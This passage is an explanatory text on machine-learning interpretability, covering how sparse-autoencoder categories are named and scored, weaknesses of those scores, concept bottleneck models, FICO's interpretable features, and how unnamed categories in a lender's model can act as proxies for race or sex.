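People can inspect fifty topics one by one. But a sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 categories, so researchers use language models to write and test the descriptions. This method, called automated interpretation, goes back to work on single neurons that OpenAI published in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version.

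The researchers first ran a large amount of text through a network and recorded which passages activated each category. For each category, they gave up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly to a language model, GPT-4o mini, which wrote a short description, such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". They then built a test set of 50 passages that activated the category at varying strengths and 50 randomly chosen passages that did not. A separate instance of GPT-4o mini read the description and predicted which passages would activate the category. The score is the share of correct predictions, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

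Suppose a lender's encoder reads loan officers' notes, and a language model has described one of its categories as "missed loan payments". Using this description, the second model answers yes for 35 of the 50 active passages and 5 of the 50 inactive ones. It classifies 35 + 45 = 80 of the 100 passages correctly, so the score is 0.80.

Such a score can mislead when the test set has many more active passages than inactive ones. Some test sets have 20 active passages and only 5 inactive ones, so a model that always answered yes would score 20/25 = 0.80 without reading anything. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages. Always answering yes then scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the description of missed payments still scores (0.70 + 0.90)/2 = 0.80.

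Two variations are common. In fuzzing, the second model receives passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the category responds to each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

### Descriptions that fit only the strongest cases

The score of 0.80 could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the results break down like this:

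| Passages | Number | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 10 | 10 |
| Moderately active | 15 | 14 |
| Weakly active | 25 | 11 |
| Inactive | 50 | 45 |

Using the description, the second model recognises all of the strongest passages but fewer than half of the weak ones. Someone who read the weak passages might find missed flights, late deliveries and overdue library books. The category would then respond to anything that failed to happen on time, and most strongly to late loan payments. The description couldn't have reflected this, because the model that wrote it was given only the strongest passages.

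The same problem would affect the afternoon's work on z1. If z1 follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the fifty highest values among 10,000 applicants are all above about 2.6. The applicant with a z1 of 1.5 isn't in that group, and neither are 99.5% of the others, but the formula multiplies everyone's z1 by 0.8. Files from the top also reveal little about what a negative z1 means. (Most sparse autoencoders avoid this last difficulty because their categories can't go below zero.)

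A partial remedy is to show the describing model examples from the whole range of activation strengths. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divided each category's active passages into four groups by strength and took five from each. But even a good sample of active passages can't reveal the gaps that absorption leaves. In that study, one category responded to words beginning with "sta", but apparently not to "state", which had its own category. The second category's description, "references to 'state'", was accurate. An expert noticed the gap only by comparing the two categories.

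### High scores for partly random categories

Korznikov and colleagues in effect repeated Armstrong and Soelberg's experiment with sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 categories on Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which part of the autoencoder had to stay at or near random values. In one of these versions, each category's decoder list started with random values and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. They scored the descriptions of 200 randomly chosen categories from each autoencoder. The average score was 0.88 for this restricted version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

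The restricted version was less random than this comparison may suggest. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a list's squared length (1 − 0.8²) free to change, so training could still move each category partway towards something useful. The encoder could also learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of the categories scored above 0.7. Training therefore affects the score, but a high average is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the categories the language model itself uses.

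Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known categories, most of them rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true categories, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

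A description can still be true of a category that training hardly shaped. Even if the category responds to measurements and quantities, the language model may not use it for anything. The lender knows that its model uses z1 because the formula gives z1 a weight of 0.8. An organisation that attaches a sparse autoencoder to a supplier's language model has to establish separately whether the model uses a category, for example by ablation.

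### Scoring a description without reading it

Chen found a different weakness, in the test sets themselves. Neuronpedia, a public website, stores descriptions of sparse-autoencoder categories along with the results of fuzzing tests. Its active passages are mostly 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the strongest response, so the ninth token is usually marked. The marks on inactive passages almost never fall on the ninth token. Answering yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore scores very well, without any need to read the description or the text. On 1,001 stored tests of 500 categories from the language model GPT-2 small, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

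Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive passages had fallen at random, the rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have been clearly better than the language models. However, a rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on where they fall, and it scored 0.969.

The language models probably weren't using the shortcut. They seldom made the same mistake as the ninth-token rule, though each was tested on only 16 passages where the rule gave the wrong answer. Chen also tested whether removing the position cue changed which categories scored best and found no sign that it did, but used only one scoring model. The finding is more a warning against reading too much into a score of 0.84, since a rule with no understanding of language can score higher.

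To find out how much the descriptions contribute, Chen ran a simulation test on 49 categories, using ordinary text cut at random points so that position provided no clues. The predicted and actual strengths had an average correlation of 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between categories. The descriptions clearly contain information, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a category's activity, so they miss much of what these categories do. Chen recommends publishing every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description.

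A score can also be repeatable without being very useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one autoencoder five times with different random choices. The automated interpretation scores averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. Chanin calculates that a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise. The gap of 0.02 that Korznikov's team found is barely larger than that.

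Chanin then compared four autoencoders that differed in a single setting, training each three times. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four, and automated interpretation wasn't one of them. A developer choosing between two similar autoencoders therefore shouldn't rely on the average score of their descriptions. Chanin could check some of the other measures against artificial data with known categories, but not automated interpretation, because the artificial categories have no words to describe. An average score is also little help to an organisation that relies on one particular name.

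### What closer inspection finds

Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to check the descriptions of 16,384 categories from Gemma-2-9B, a larger Google model. Three language models had written descriptions of every category, and each description had three automated scores. The researchers each spent about two hours looking at examples, judging whether the descriptions fitted them, and looking for the reason when a description didn't fit. Some categories were noisy, meaning that no one could see a pattern in the passages that activated them.

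For comparison, one of the paper's authors spent about eight hours classifying 233 categories, after consulting a language model's suggestions. A procedure that used only the automated scores accepted 58% of the noisy categories in this set as well explained and correctly identified only 10% of them. The three researchers identified between 67% and 87% in their sessions. The automated procedure's cut-off for a good description was fairly lenient, because Kim and colleagues chose it to divide the categories roughly in half. A stricter cut-off would have accepted fewer noisy categories but rejected more sound descriptions.

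The researchers estimated that about half of the 16,384 categories were well explained and about 45% were noisy. These shares are rough because each researcher classified only about 100 categories by hand and a small classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The classifier's labels often disagreed with the reference set.

The order in which a person sees the evidence may also affect their judgment. One researcher read the proposed descriptions before the examples. This researcher rejected the description "missing" for one category after finding few matching passages, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". That change was arguably correct, but the same researcher reversed two other rejections in a similar way, while the two who had studied the examples first did not. Kim and colleagues concluded that people should form their own idea of a category before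 they see a suggested name.

Another way to check names is to start from labels that people have already attached to the data. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used photographs of birds with labels such as "striped belly", and everyday scenes with labels for the objects in them. For each label, they searched for a category, or a combination of up to three, that was active on the images with that label and inactive on the others. Combinations matched the labels better than single categories did. For example, "striped belly" might correspond to one category for stripes and another for bellies, so the full label would be the wrong name for either one.

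But a category may match a label for the wrong reason. If most striped birds in the collection sit on branches, a category for branches will match "striped belly" fairly well. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image editor to make pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect, such as the same bird with a solid belly and with a striped one, and checked the results by hand. In 100 such pairs, the categories matched to "striped" might be active on 20 of the original pictures and 70 of the edited ones, so their activation rate rises by 0.5. Those matched to "solid" might go from 80 to 50, so their rate falls by 0.3. The score is the rise minus the change in the categories that should fall, or 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8.

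This score dropped almost to zero for an autoencoder with random weights, whereas an existing measure of how consistently categories respond to similar images barely changed. The score also revealed problems that matching alone had missed. For one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird pictures, adding categories improved the match with the labels up to a fairly large size, but the response to edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. With more categories, it is easier to find one that matches a label by chance. For the everyday scenes, a better match did not predict a better response to edits.

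Categories can be even harder to name when the data aren't words or pictures. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) examined 141 rarely active categories from Boltz-1, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a test derived from the word-intrusion test, they gave a language model four stretches of protein that activated a category and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. A category passed if the language model was right at least half the time, compared with one time in five by guessing. Only 17 categories (12%) passed.

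Some of the other 124 may have a pattern that the judge missed. In an early version of the test, which allowed only very short answers, the judge found the intruder in 17% of trials on categories with an obvious pattern. When allowed longer answers, it found the intruder in 97%. The judge also seemed to rely mainly on which amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, the researchers had highlighted. A simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids was right in 36% of all trials, compared with 34% for the judge. A meaningful category would probably fail such a test if its pattern lay in an amino acid's surroundings.

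Jedryszek and Crook then treated the descriptions of the 17 successful categories as predictions about biology. For example, a category described as responding to the places where a protein holds a zinc atom should be active unusually often at recorded zinc-binding sites. Every description was right about the amino acid involved, as expected, since the language model that wrote it had the amino acids highlighted in its input. Claims about the amino acid's surroundings held up in 11 of the 16 testable cases. The other five descriptions combined a correct amino acid with a context that the records didn't support, and a reader could not have told them from the accurate ones.

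### Names as leads for further work

Some of the descriptions that held up were very specific. One category responded to a particular amino acid in a short sequence called the HRD motif, which occurs in kinases, a family of enzymes. It responded to nine of the 23 copies in the data, and to nothing else in proteins that contained the motif. Nobody had given the autoencoder labels for the motif. Biologists already knew about it, but the same procedure could point them to something they don't know.

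Defenders of sparse autoencoders think this is the right use for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) titled their paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. The results from Klotz's team fit the second half of that advice, since none of their autoencoders matched the human labels nearly as well as a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples. A lender that has a list of broker applications and wants to know whether its encoder picks them up should train a probe or use concept erasure instead of searching for a category that somebody has named "broker". If it knows in advance which concepts the model ought to use, it could also consider a concept bottleneck model, which has to predict those concepts before it makes its final prediction.

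An autoencoder is more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Suppose refusals suddenly rise sharply at one branch of the lender, though its applicants' finances look normal. Someone lists the categories that are most active on that branch's files and finds one described as "text in capital letters". A new employee there has been typing all the notes in capitals. The lender retypes fifty of the notes in lower case and runs them again, and the predicted risks fall. Few auditors would have thought to test for capital letters. The asthma error was found in a similar way.

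A rough description that is right half the time can be a good source of ideas, but it is a very poor basis for a rule. If the description had been wrong here and retyping the notes had made no difference, the lender would have lost an afternoon and moved on to the next category. The same error could have done more harm if the lender had written a policy around the name, because nothing in the daily running of the model would reveal the mistake.

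### What a name should pass before anyone relies on it

Suppose the lender's analysts have read the fifty files and propose to call z1 "recent borrowing to repay other debts". If the lender wants to use this name in its review rule, it should first decide what result would count as a pass, as Armstrong and Soelberg advised, because people who already like the name will find almost any result reasonable.

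Someone who knows the name should then be able to predict z1 for applicants whose applications weren't used to choose it. The lender could draw 100 new applications, 25 from each quarter of the range of z1, and ask a loan officer who knows z1 only by its name to say whether each applicant's z1 is above or below the middle. Suppose the officer gets 78 right with the proposed name and 52 right with a name borrowed from another category. The proposed name is then clearly informative, but sorting the same applications by total debt gets 75 right. With 100 applications, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the lender has no evidence that its name is better than "high debt".

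Harder cases would help to separate the two. Jedryszek and Crook recommend choosing intruders that share the obvious feature with the genuine examples, so that a judge has to notice something more. For the lender, this means pairing two applicants with the same total debt, only one of whom has borrowed to repay another loan. The lender should also check each quarter of the range separately, since the name came from the top and may not fit the bottom.

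Next, z1 should change when the lender edits what the name refers to, and stay the same when it edits something else. Staff could take 50 real applications and relabel an existing loan as one that the applicant took out to repay another, without changing the total debt. Now that z1 has a name, staff can predict that it should rise, which they couldn't do before. If z1 rises by 0.5 on average, that is evidence for the name. If it also rises by 0.4 when staff delete the employer's name, the category includes something that its own name leaves out, and a review rule based on z1 will flag people whose applications are unusual only in having that field blank.

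Finally, the lender should check whether the name still fits after retraining. It can retrain the encoder with a different random seed, find the new category closest to z1 on its stored applications, and repeat the other two tests on that category with the same name. Any large difference in the results means that the name describes only one version of the encoder.

A name that fails this last test may still be true. In the protein model, the category for the HRD motif and four categories for zinc sites fell below the researchers' cut-off for stability across training runs, although the biological records supported their descriptions. If Jedryszek and Crook had discarded every unstable category at the start, they would have lost some of their most specific findings. The lender can use such a name while the encoder stays frozen, but has to withdraw it when the encoder changes.

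How thoroughly a name should be tested depends on its use. An analyst who wants ideas about a rise in refusals can work with untested descriptions. If a lender uses the name in a rule that sends people to review, it should keep all three results on file, along with the encoder version, the range of z1 tested and the date. It should repeat the prediction test when the reference set or the mix of applicants changes.

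## Can names be built in from the start, and at what cost?

A name that an analyst gives z1 after training has to pass several tests, and the lender may have to withdraw it after the next update. The lender could instead choose the names first and build a model that has to use them. It could make the model predict a list of named concepts before predicting default, limit each learned category to one or two named inputs, or give up learned categories and use only features that loan officers chose. Each option reduces accuracy or takes more labour, and a category can still carry information that its name doesn't cover.

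### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages. The first stage, f, turns the inputs x into scores for concepts that people have named in advance. The second stage, g, predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

predicted outcome = g(f(x))

The term comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which applied the design to knee x-rays and photographs of birds. For the x-rays, f scores clinical signs such as bone spurs, and g uses them to grade the severity of arthritis. For the birds, f scores 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and g picks one of 200 species. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the outcome, and when the two stages learn together it minimises this sum:

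error on the outcome + λ × error on the concepts

The number λ determines how much the concept labels count.

The main attraction is that people can correct the concepts by hand. Suppose the lender's first stage reads an applicant's bank statements and gives scores between 0 and 1 for c1, "unstable income", and c2, "recent borrowing to repay other debts". The second stage is:

log-odds of default = −2.5 + 1.5·c1 + 1.0·c2

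An applicant with c1 = 0.9 and c2 = 0.2 has log-odds of −0.95, or a 28% risk of default. A loan officer finds that the applicant has a permanent job but changed banks in June, so half the year's salary is missing from the statements. The officer sets c1 to 0, a correction nobody could make to z1, and the predicted risk falls to 9%.

Koh and colleagues report that accuracy improved significantly when they corrected the model's mistakes on concepts. In a later survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe a large study with less encouraging results. Correcting some sets of concepts easily fixed a wrong prediction, but correcting others did not fix it at all. A loan officer with time to check only two concepts would need to know which two are most likely to fix a wrong prediction if corrected.

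Koh and colleagues call their models' accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks, but people had to label all those concepts. A newer variant avoids the labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and a general-purpose image model score them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) compares this variant with an ordinary network. The variant identified the species correctly in 58.8% of the bird photographs, against 68.0% for the ordinary network. With a more powerful image encoder, the figures were 77.1% and 78.7%, so most of the gap disappeared. On pictures of skin lesions, however, the variant was correct for only 46.0%, against 82.2%, perhaps because the image model could not score dermatological concepts reliably. De Santis and colleagues were promoting a rival design and kept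 most of the concept lists short, so other tests might find smaller gaps.

### When a concept carries more than its name

The second stage uses only the concept scores, but a score between 0 and 1 can carry more information than a yes or a no. Researchers call it leakage when a score also carries other information that helps to predict the outcome.

Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both have red wings and match on every other concept in the list. A model that used the concepts as named could only guess between them. But the first stage might learn to score "red wings" at 0.9 for species A and 0.7 for species B. Both scores count as a yes, so the concept looks 100% accurate. If the second stage calculates the log-odds of species A as −8 + 10c, where c is the "red wings" score, it gives birds of species A a 73% probability of being A and birds of species B a 27% probability.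 The model then identifies every bird correctly because the score contains information other than whether the wings are red.

The training sum explains how this can happen. On the usual logarithmic measure of error, scoring a red-winged bird at 0.7 instead of 0.9 adds 0.25 to the concept error, but the outcome error falls by 0.38 for every bird of either species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) sets λ, the weight on the concept error, at 0.01 for the bird photographs, which would shrink the penalty of 0.25 to 0.0025.

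Leakage also undermines corrections. If a birdwatcher changes the score from 0.7 to 1 because the wings are plainly red, the log-odds rise to 2. The model then assigns an 88% probability to species A, although the bird belongs to species B and the correction was accurate.

Sinha and Zhang's survey describes several experiments that found leakage or something close to it. Mahinpei and colleagues found in 2021 that training both stages together caused significant leakage, even when they removed the correlations between concepts. Margeloiu's team mapped which parts of an image influenced each concept score and found that they included irrelevant areas such as the background. Another group covered the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still gave values for that concept. The survey gives no figures for these results, so they are evidence that leakage occurs but don't indicate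 how much accuracy depends on it.

The bird labels may partly explain this. Koh and colleagues assumed that all birds of a species share the same attributes, so they gave every training photograph of a species the same labels. A first stage that recognised a species by its beak could therefore get the wing colour right without using the wing. The x-ray labels don't have this flaw, since two knees with the same grade can have different signs.

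One remedy is to add some unlabelled concepts, or a side channel from the inputs straight to the outcome, to carry the extra information. The named concepts may then carry less of it, but part of the model no longer has names. Sinha and Zhang compared ten designs on six properties, including protection against leakage, and found that none had all six.

Concepts can be defined more strictly when records are made up of codes. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, point out that a black box produces the concepts in an ordinary bottleneck model. In their method, each concept is a list of health-record codes, and a patient's record has the concept if it contains at least one of them. An algorithm proposes codes that would improve the predictions, and a clinician accepts or rejects each one. A clinician would probably accept "generalized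 anxiety" under "anxiety" and reject "other insomnia", even if adding insomnia would make the concept more predictive of psychiatric outcomes. No other information can leak into the concept, because the list defines it completely. Lage and Doshi-Velez report that the method predicts about as well as other transparent methods, though they tested it with simulated clinicians.

### Concepts that training finds by itself

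Some models keep the two stages but learn the concepts without labels, so people have to name the concepts afterwards. Sinha and Zhang consider these models less reliable. One model trained on dashboard-camera footage relied mostly on the background and neglected red lights. Images of the same class often activate completely different concepts. People usually have to infer what a concept means from a few example images. The constraints meant to make the concepts understandable also tend to reduce accuracy.

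De Santis and colleagues designed their Learnable Concept-Based Model, or LCBM, to do better. For each image, it marks every concept as present or absent and gives it an embedding of 128 numbers. In a study with 72 participants, they compared LCBM's concepts with those of one older model, BotCL. Participants looked for the intruder among five images, chose the image that completed a set, and described a concept in one or two words. Their accuracy with LCBM was up to 25% higher at finding intruders and up to 64% higher at completing sets, depending on the dataset. Their descriptions of the same concept also agreed more closely. However, the example images were the ones that activated each concept most strongly, so the study has the same limitation as automated interpretation from the strongest cases.

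De Santis and colleagues say that LCBM's accuracy is always within 1–2% of an ordinary network's. Their detailed results mostly support this, but on the birds LCBM scored 60.5% against 68.0%. (With the more powerful encoder, the gap was only 0.6 points.)

This accuracy depends partly on information that the names leave out. The embedding for "vehicle", for example, can also record the vehicle's colour and size. Accuracy rose as the researchers lengthened the embeddings, then levelled off. LCBM also calculates new concept weights for every image, so an auditor can read the sum behind one prediction but can't check a single formula that applies to every case, as they could with the lender's.

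### Categories made from one or two inputs

FICO, the credit-scoring company, has patented a way to keep a neural network while limiting what each learned category can combine. It calls these categories interpretable latent features. FICO's *Deep Dive* describes how developers first train a network with a penalty on the total size of its weights, which pushes most of them towards zero. They keep any category that has only one or two inputs left. If a category still has more than two, they train a separate network to reproduce it, with the same penalty, and repeat this until every category connected directly to the inputs has at most two.

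One category might combine the number of debts over $500 that have gone to collection with the age of a person's credit history. Nalborski (2025), in the FICO presentation *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, shows why each category must have so few inputs. He divides each input's contribution into three levels and writes a description for every combination. Two inputs need 3² = 9 descriptions, three need 27 and six need 729, which he considers unmanageable. Even with two inputs, no single name fits everybody, because the category may mean "many collections" for one applicant and "short credit history" for another.

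The limit also doesn't apply to the whole network. When developers split a category with four inputs, later layers recombine the pieces, and the result depends on all four inputs again. An auditor can name the pieces, but the combination may be as hard to describe as the original category.

In their patent, *System and method for generating explainable latent features of machine learning models*, Zoldi and Rahman (2021) claim that simplifying the network causes no "perceptible loss in predictive power", but they give no figures. They concede that a simplified network may miss subtle patterns in small groups, and suggest training separate networks for different segments of the population. FICO's *Fighting Bias* describes performance on public census data as very similar to an ordinary network's. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and independent tests of the method are hard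 to find.

FICO told Electronic Payments International that a scorecard for predicting which customers would give up their credit card improved by about 10% when FICO added a single combination of two inputs, how often and how recently customers had used the card. But machine learning with a much larger set of features improved performance by another 15%, so a few readable pairs may not capture everything. *DNN2LR* (2021) describes a similar approach, which uses a neural network to find useful combinations of named inputs and adds them to a logistic regression.

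### Using only features that experts chose

The lender could also do without learned categories. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in a 2019 article that this often reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. When the data are a well-prepared table of meaningful features, complex methods often do no better than much simpler ones. She also argued that people who can read their model notice problems in the data and fix them before the next round of training, and that the resulting improvement can outweigh a small difference between methods.

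Credit scoring provides some evidence that a model can be built from nameable parts without losing accuracy. For FICO's public challenge to build an explainable credit-risk model, Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) entered a model made of subscales, each with a meaning people could state. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, they reported that it was as accurate as other neural networks. Caruana's team had a similar result with pneumonia records, where their readable curves were roughly as accurate as the best opaque methods.

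FICO's own comparisons are more mixed. They use the KS statistic, which is the largest gap between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who score below the same cut-off. If 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers score below a cut-off, the gap there is 40 points. *Deep But Explainable* (Zoldi and Rahman, 2019) reports that a neural network improved the KS of the FICO Score by less than 2%, which would raise a KS of 40 to less than 40.8. For a portfolio of home-equity loans, the improvement over a scorecard was about 15%, which would raise a KS of 40 to about 46.

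According to the same presentation, building the FICO Score model takes 40 hours of work with a neural network and 800 with the existing approach. Experts may have matched the network so closely because they had already done a great deal of work to find good features by hand. A network may add more where nobody has done that work, which could explain the larger gain on home-equity loans. A lender that wants named features without losing accuracy can therefore expect to spend more staff time on the model.

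A small average loss of accuracy can also hide a large loss for some borrowers. Chen, Ye and Ye (2022), in *Interpretable Selective Learning in Credit Risk*, found that logistic regression was good enough for most of the data, but that a small neural network was much more accurate on certain portions. A 1% loss of accuracy overall could mean no loss for nine-tenths of applicants and a 10% loss for the rest.

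Rudin's argument applies less well when the inputs mean nothing individually. A doctor can't learn anything from the weight on one pixel of a million-pixel x-ray. The same is true of the weight on the ninth word of a letter, or on one card payment among 3,000. Someone has to summarise such data before a person can read them, and every summary leaves something out. An account that held £1,000 all quarter has the same average balance as one that fell steadily from £2,000 to nothing, though the second customer is probably in more trouble. An expert who thinks of this can add a feature for the trend. A learned encoder may find patterns that no expert would think of, but then the lender again has to work out what they are.

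Rudin also helped to develop ProtoPNet, an interpretable image model that explains its answers by pointing to similar parts of training images instead of naming concepts. In De Santis's tests it identified 55.8% of the birds, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary network. On a broader collection of 200 kinds of object, the figures were 39.6% and 57.6%.

### A name has to suit its reader

Even when experts choose every feature, the people who use the model may not understand those features. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) draw on their experience in five fields, including child-welfare screening in the United States. Screeners there decide whether to investigate a report of possible abuse. A linear regression model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, using more than 400 features made by hand from demographic data, criminal records and earlier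 referrals.

Zytek and colleagues worked with social workers and social scientists for a year. In a series of user studies, they showed screeners how much each feature had contributed to a score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation.

Some features had awkward wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others seemed irrelevant to the screeners, such as whether the family received food aid. One expert understood the feature indicating that both parents' dates of birth were missing, but couldn't see why this would protect a child, as the model's weight implied. The name was arguably useful here, because it helped the expert notice a weight that somebody ought to investigate, like the doctors who questioned the asthma term.

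Zytek and colleagues trace much of the trouble to the form in which a model needs its data. A model-ready feature is in the format that makes the model work best. Developers may have rescaled it, filled in its missing values or split it into yes/no columns. An interpretable feature is in a form that matches how its users think about the real world. Software libraries offer many tools for making data model-ready but often none for converting them back, so Zytek's team listed some conversions that had helped or might help:

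| Model-ready form | Form for the reader |
|---|---|
| Elevation of a patch of forest, rescaled: 0.784 | 3,179 metres, or "subalpine" |
| "Gender is male: TRUE" | "Gender: male" |
| "The child has siblings: FALSE" | "The child has no siblings" |
| Separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse referrals | Total number of referrals |
| A missing sensor reading, filled in with an estimate | The same value, marked as an estimate |
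| Average pulse | The original pulse recording |

The last conversion replaces summaries with the original data, the reverse of the conversion for referrals. Child-welfare screeners had too much information, and adding up related counts could reduce it. But six clinicians predicting complications after heart surgery found averages less useful than the original signals. Security analysts also preferred the raw network logs to the model's features, because they needed to see which web addresses an infected computer had contacted. In online education, by contrast, broad features were the most useful, such as "participation", which combines measures like hours of video watched and homework attempted. A name that suits an instructor may be too vague for an analyst who has to act on the details.

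The evidence for this comes mostly from the researchers' own experience in these projects, and they don't report whether better wording led to better decisions. They also found little help in other research. Of 106 papers they reviewed that mentioned interpretable features, only 30 offered a definition or measure, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study.

Before investing in new names, the lender could test them by planting errors in ten of 40 applications and showing the same 40 to two groups of loan officers, one with the model-ready features and one with the converted ones. If both groups catch four of the ten errors, the new names haven't helped the officers find errors, though they may be more pleasant to read. The lender should repeat the test with the data scientists who maintain the model, since they may need the details that the conversion removes.

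Converted features can also mislead. An explanation in terms of "total referrals" doesn't show whether the model weights one kind of referral far more heavily than another. If developers instead restrict the model itself to features people already find meaningful, it can't discover patterns that nobody expected. Zytek and colleagues also warn of deliberate abuse. The developer of a model that predicts reoffending could put race into a broad category called "socioeconomic factors", so people who read the explanation wouldn't find out that race had raised someone's score.

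## Can an unnamed category stand in for race or sex without anyone noticing?

Race can influence a score even if nobody has tried to hide its influence. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, give the classic example of redlining, in which a lender excludes race from its decisions but uses the applicant's zip code. In a segregated city, the zip code carries much of the same information as race, so it acts as a proxy. A proxy is an input, category or combination of categories that carries information about a protected trait such as race or sex.

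A reviewer who finds "postcode" in a list of inputs can object to it immediately, because most people know that neighbourhoods differ by race and can look up by how much. Nobody has that knowledge about an unnamed category like z1, so a reviewer has to compare its values with the race of real applicants to find out whether it follows race, and nothing in the formula suggests the need to check.

### Why deleting the trait is not enough

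Deleting the race column stops the encoder from reading race directly, but the other inputs may still reveal it. Adler and colleagues measured this on a census dataset of 48,842 Americans by predicting each attribute from the rest. They scored the predictions with the kappa statistic, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Sex scored 0.62 and race about 0.24, so in this dataset deleting the sex column would still leave much of the information about sex in the other columns.

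Training may also push an encoder to reconstruct the trait. Suppose lenders used to charge one group higher interest, and its members defaulted more often as a result. Any mixture of address, job history and spending that identifies the group will then improve predictions of default, so training will favour it. Even if the trait doesn't help to predict default, z1 may contain information about it because the inputs it combines do.

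### How weak proxies add up

Suppose that z1 and z2 are uncorrelated with each other and that each has a correlation of 0.4 with a protected trait. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the trait's variance that a category explains, which here is 16% for each. Because the categories don't overlap, the shares add up:

0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32

Together, the two categories explain 32% of the variance in group membership, as much as a single category with a correlation of 0.57. If the lender investigates only categories with a correlation above 0.5, it will investigate neither, though their sum would exceed the threshold. If the two groups are equal in size and the values within each are bell-shaped, someone who saw only z1 could guess an applicant's group correctly 67% of the time, and someone who saw both categories could do so 75% of the time.

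The problem grows with the number of categories. Thirty uncorrelated categories, each correlated at just 0.15 with the trait, together explain 67.5% of its variance. Under the same assumptions, guessing a person's group from any one category is right 56% of the time, and guessing from all thirty is right 93% of the time. A reviewer who checked each category separately would find only correlations that looked too small to matter.

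*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a paper on credit decisions, uses artificial data with a similar structure, in which 10,000 applicants each have ten financial features, five proxies and five columns of noise. Each proxy's average differs by half a standard deviation between the two groups. If the proxies are otherwise independent, one proxy identifies an applicant's group correctly 60% of the time, and all five together do so 71% of the time. Creditworthiness depends only on the financial features, so a model doesn't need to give the proxies any weight. A lender could plant proxies like these in artificial data to test whether its audit catches them.

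### Comparing outcomes and training a probe

The simplest test is to compare decisions across groups. If the lender approves 70% of men and 56% of women, an auditor can see the 14-point gap without knowing what the model's categories mean. But the comparison doesn't show whether z1 causes the gap, or whether the women who applied had lower incomes or more debt. Equal approval rates wouldn't rule out a category that stands in for sex, since z1 could lower women's scores while z2 raises them by the same amount.

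To test whether the categories together reveal a trait such as race or sex, an auditor can train a probe to predict the trait from all of them at once, using half of the applicants, and then test it on the other half. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, the categories contain information about the trait. A probe catches the thirty weak proxies that checking each category separately would miss.

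A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the probe may be too simple to find the information. *FairSplit* (2026) divides an image model's embedding into a part meant to carry a sensitive attribute and a "fair" part meant to exclude it. In a test with a model that recognises wavy hair, a linear probe on the fair part identified the attribute with a balanced accuracy of 64.4%, where guessing would score 50%. A small neural network reached 94.8% on the same part. An auditor who had tried only the linear probe would have thought most of the information was gone.

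Looking at a plot can be equally misleading. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) studies medical models that learn to match images with text. The researchers plotted the embeddings, coloured the points by sensitive attributes, and saw no clear pattern. They still suspected that the embeddings encoded these attributes, because the models performed differently across groups, especially age groups. They then tested simple probes and concluded that the embeddings did encode them. A plot of this kind shows only two combinations of an embedding's numbers, so it can easily miss a trait spread thinly over hundreds of them.

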